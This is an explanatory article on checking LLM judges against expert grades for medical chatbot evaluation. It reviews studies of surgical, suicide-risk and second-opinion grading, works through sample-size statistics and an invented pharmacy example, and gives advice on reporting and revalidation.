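Correcting a judge's totals takes a steady supply of expert grades, so a team benefits from knowing which criteria need them. For each criterion, the team can let the judge grade alone, have experts check a sample of its grades, or not use the judge.

The choice also depends on what the grade is for. A judge that misses a tenth of the bad answers may be good enough to show whether a chatbot has improved since the last version, but missing a tenth is much more serious if nobody else checks the answers before patients read them.

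Grades are easiest to leave to an LLM judge when the question has a short, known answer. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* tests an AI system called MIRA and uses an LLM judge to grade diagnoses. A physician who didn't know whether a person or MIRA had made each diagnosis agreed with the judge on 96.5% of 200 cases. The disagreements were mostly about how specific a diagnosis had to be. With only one physician, there is no baseline for how often physicians agree with each other, but a task this narrow leaves little room for disagreement.

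### Questions about surgery

The judge in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, by Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), did well on a harder task. It graded a virtual assistant's answers to surgical patients' questions at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. The study covers 1,285 exchanges with 112 patients. Two physicians graded each exchange independently, then settled any disagreement, with a third physician's help when needed.

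Each grade combined two decisions: whether the assistant should handle the question and whether it responded properly. Questions about how to care for a wound, for example, were in scope. For questions out of scope, such as those about insurance, the proper response was to decline or redirect the patient.

| Physicians' grade | Exchanges | Judge gave the same grade |
|---|---|---|
| Within the remit, handled well | 884 | 94.1% |
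| Within the remit, handled badly | 324 | 90.7% |
| Outside the remit, handled well | 44 | 95.5% |
| Outside the remit, handled badly | 33 | 84.9% |

The judge and the physicians agreed on 93.1% of exchanges, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.852. The judge passed 35 (9.8%) of the 357 exchanges that the physicians considered badly handled. If physicians had read only the 372 exchanges that the judge failed, 29% of the total, they would have found 322 of the 357 bad ones. About one in 26 of the exchanges they skipped would have been bad.

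Several conditions favoured the judge. Its prompt turned the physicians' rubric into a decision tree, with worked examples and rules for awkward cases. The judge also had the approved guidance that the assistant had retrieved, along with a separate knowledge base. The researchers refined the prompt on 132 practice questions written by physicians, then left it unchanged for the real patients. The sample also contained enough bad responses that a judge that passed everything would have agreed with the physicians only 72% of the time.

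Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was both the assistant and the judge, so it may have favoured its own answers. The totals show no sign of this, since the judge failed slightly more exchanges than the physicians did. Only the judge failed 50 of the exchanges, half of them for responses it considered incomplete or too general. But any errors that the assistant made and the judge missed because of a shared weakness would be among the 35 bad exchanges it passed. The study also covers only one assistant in one hospital group.

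### Conversations about suicide

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) report similarly good results on a more sensitive subject. They tested VERA-MH, an automated evaluation of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. LLMs played the users in 90 conversations with three chatbots. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation on five criteria, using a 30-item form. Four LLM judges used the same form. The possible ratings were "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" and "not relevant".

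Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between GPT-4o and their consensus. Adding GPT-4o as another rater lowered the clinicians' alpha by only 0.01, to 0.76. Counting disagreements between individual raters gives a fairer comparison, because it doesn't involve a consensus. GPT-4o and an individual clinician disagreed on 232 of 1,350 pairs of ratings, while two clinicians disagreed on 229 of 1,350.

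By these measures GPT-4o was as good as another clinician, but it rated harm less strictly than clinicians did on the AI boundaries criterion, which covers, among other things, whether the chatbot diagnosed the user. Clinicians chose "high potential for harm" in 13.7% of their ratings on this criterion, compared with 3.3% for GPT-4o. Clinicians gave that rating because of a diagnosis in 27 of 270 ratings, and GPT-4o did so in 1 of 90. The overall alpha doesn't show this difference, and a team using GPT-4o would need people to check for diagnoses.

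Of the four judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed most closely with the clinicians' consensus (alpha 0.82) but was the worst at catching harm. It caught 82 of the 106 ratings of high potential for harm, while GPT-5.2, with an alpha of 0.78, caught 90. The difference is small, but even GPT-5.2 missed about one in seven of these ratings.

The clinicians had trained together and received feedback during the study, which probably raised their agreement. They all worked for Spring Health, which also employs researchers on the study. They found the simulated users' way of communicating only somewhat realistic, so the judge might do worse with real users.

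### Large gaps between criteria

The largest comparison, *Physicians and artificial intelligence diverge in evaluating large language models on real clinical cases* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable to LLM judges. It compared the ratings of over 400 physicians with those of matched AI evaluators. According to *AI Consilium*, the two sets of ratings differed substantially. Collaco and colleagues say the ratings pointed in the same direction, but that the AI evaluators didn't fully capture the context and clinical nuance in the physicians' judgements. Both descriptions could be true if the AI evaluators ranked the answers much as the physicians did but were stricter or more lenient.

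The results of *AI Consilium* itself support its advice to check a judge separately on each criterion. Bokov, Panin and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to score AI-written second opinions from 0 to 3, and tuned its instructions for each criterion to match physicians' scores. On cases they had kept out of the tuning, the average error was 0.78 points, but it varied widely:

| Criterion | Average error, in points |
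|---|---|
| Management plan | 0.50 |
| Differential diagnosis (the list of possible causes) | 0.56 |
| Factual grounding | 0.63 |
| Safety | 1.07 |
| Final conclusion | 1.67 |

An error of 1.67 is very poor on this scale, because a grader that gave every report 1.5 without reading it would never be off by more than 1.5 points. The published errors include a penalty, possibly for gradings without a usable score, which may explain part of the high error. Tuning roughly halved the 1.22 error on factual grounding but slightly increased the 1.00 error on safety.

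These figures are rough. They are all multiples of 1/27 or 1/18, which suggests that each comes from only six to nine physician ratings, with three gradings by the judge. The difference between 0.50 and 0.63 therefore means little, but the difference between 0.50 and 1.67 is large enough to take seriously.

### How many answers to grade

The approximate 95% margin of error for an agreement rate *p*, measured on *n* answers, is

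margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

At 88% agreement, a sample of 100 answers has a margin of error of 6.4 percentage points. The SourceCheckup study also found 88% agreement, and its 284 claim-source pairs give a margin of 3.8 points. Getting the margin down to 2 points would take about 1,000 answers.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but a judge that misunderstands a question may misgrade every answer to it. With *m* answers per question, *n* answers are worth only about

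*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's errors on answers to the same question. With six answers per question and a ρ of 0.2, the divisor is 2. The margin for 100 answers rises to 9 points, and for 284 it rises to 5.3. Experts' time therefore goes further on one answer to each of 100 questions than on six answers to each of 17. The Mayo Clinic study has the same problem, because each patient contributed about 11 exchanges on average and its confidence intervals don't allow for this.

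In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), three senior physicians graded each of 100 items per measure, and on at least one measure the judge matched their consensus on all 100. With a sample that small, the true rate of disagreement could still be nearly 4%.

The number of bad answers in the sample usually matters more than the total number of answers. If 12 of 100 answers are bad and the judge catches nine, its catch rate is 75%, but the 95% interval runs from 47% to 91%. Adding answers that are likely to be bad narrows this interval with little extra grading, as long as the team doesn't also use them to estimate how common bad answers are.

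### An invented team decides

Suppose a clinic is testing a chatbot that uses the clinic's leaflets to answer patients' questions about blood pressure medicines. Two pharmacists and an LLM judge grade its answers to 300 different questions as pass or fail on evidence support, clarity and safety. The pharmacists grade independently and then settle their disagreements.

The team agrees on its rules before anyone sees the results:

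- The judge grades a criterion alone if it catches at least 80% of the answers that the pharmacists fail, with the whole 95% interval above 80%. An equivalence test must also show that its failure rate is within 5 percentage points of theirs.
- If the judge misses either limit, it can grade with spot checks, provided its agreement with the individual pharmacists is no more than 5 points below their agreement with each other.
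- Otherwise, the judge doesn't grade the criterion.
- On safety, the judge must catch at least 95% of failures, with the whole interval above 95%. Spot checks are not an option, and there is no limit on false alarms.

| | Evidence support | Clarity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists' agreement with each other | 91% | 78% | 94% |
| Judge's average agreement with each pharmacist | 90% | 76% | 90% |
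| Answers the pharmacists failed | 80 | 90 | 15 |
| Failures the judge caught | 72 (90%) | 54 (60%) | 13 (87%) |
| Good answers the judge failed | 11 | 12 | 20 |
| Decision | Judge alone | Spot checks | Judge doesn't grade |

On evidence support, the interval for the judge's catch rate runs from 81% to 95%, so its lower end is just above the limit. The judge failed 83 answers and the pharmacists failed 80, which is close enough to pass the equivalence test. The judge can therefore grade evidence support without pharmacists, for answers drawn from the same leaflets.

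On clarity, the judge agrees with the pharmacists about as well as they agree with each other, but it fails 22% of the answers, while the pharmacists fail 30%. Each month the pharmacists grade a random 50 answers for clarity, and the team uses their grades to correct the judge's count of unclear answers. The team doesn't use the judge to decide which answers need rewriting, because it misses 40% of the unclear ones. It would also help to ask some patients whether they find the answers clear.

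The judge may be good enough to grade safety, but the team can't tell from only 15 unsafe answers. Agreement is 90%, the same as for evidence support, but the interval for the judge's catch rate runs from 62% to 96%. Even a judge that caught every unsafe answer would have to be tested on 73 of them to meet the limit. At the rate in this sample, finding that many would take about 1,460 answers. The pharmacists could write unsafe answers instead, though invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

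The team can still use the judge to choose which answers the pharmacists read first, starting with those it fails on safety. Collaco and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which physicians concentrate on uncertain or potentially unsafe responses. The pharmacists also need to read a random sample of the answers the judge passes, to find out what it misses. They should grade these before seeing the judge's verdict.

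Before sorting answers by the judge's own confidence, the team would have to show that the judge's low-confidence grades are wrong more often than its high-confidence ones. The abstention results from Philipp and colleagues are not encouraging.

### What to report

A report on a judge should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the decision. For each criterion, it should give the numbers of passes and failures from the judge and from the experts, how well the experts agreed before they settled their differences, and the limits the team set, with the date it set them. The number of separate questions or patients matters as much as the number of answers. The report should also give separate results for each answering model.

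The report should also give the judge's exact version, settings, full prompt and grading dates. Collaco and colleagues provide nearly all of this, including a complete table of matching and conflicting grades. But they say they accessed the judge on 30 June 2026, while the exchanges it graded continued until 6 August. If a company updates a model without changing its name, only the dates can show which version produced a grade.

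### When to validate again

A new version of the judge needs a new check, even if it comes from the same company. In the VERA-MH study, the alpha between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 was 0.78. When each model graded the conversations five times, the alpha across its own runs was 0.98 for GPT-4o and 0.93 for GPT-5.2. Switching versions therefore changed far more ratings than rerunning the same one. The check takes little work, because the team can give the new judge the answers that experts have already graded. Running the same test every few months would also reveal unannounced changes to the judge.

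A new answering model requires new expert grades, because the judge may agree with experts less on one model's answers than on another's. When GPT-4o was the judge, its alpha with the clinicians' consensus was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for those with Google's Gemini 3, though each figure comes from only 30 conversations. A bias toward its own answers probably isn't the main reason for the difference, since the clinicians also agreed with one another most on GPT-4o's conversations.

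The judge also needs to be checked when human-written answers are added. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, older judges from OpenAI, Google and Meta all favoured AI-drafted replies to patients over clinicians' drafts on completeness, correctness, clarity and empathy. A team that had validated these judges only on AI answers could have wrongly concluded that the AI wrote better replies than the clinicians.

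A new language also requires new expert grades, as the Rwandan results suggest, and so does a revised rubric, because the old grades were based on different criteria. A judge using a published rubric still needs a local check. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) assembled 9,217 scores by 11 physicians from seven earlier studies and found that leading models given only the published rubric often matched the physicians poorly. Its judge, PrecepTron, needs only a handful of scored examples per task, but these calibrate it to a particular panel of physicians. A clinic whose experts hold different standards would have to supply its own examples and test the result.

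Each time a team adjusts the judge's prompt to fit a set of expert-graded answers, those answers become a less reliable test of the judge. After several rounds, the judge may do well on them without having improved on other answers. The team should keep some graded answers out of prompt adjustment and replace them once they have influenced a decision.
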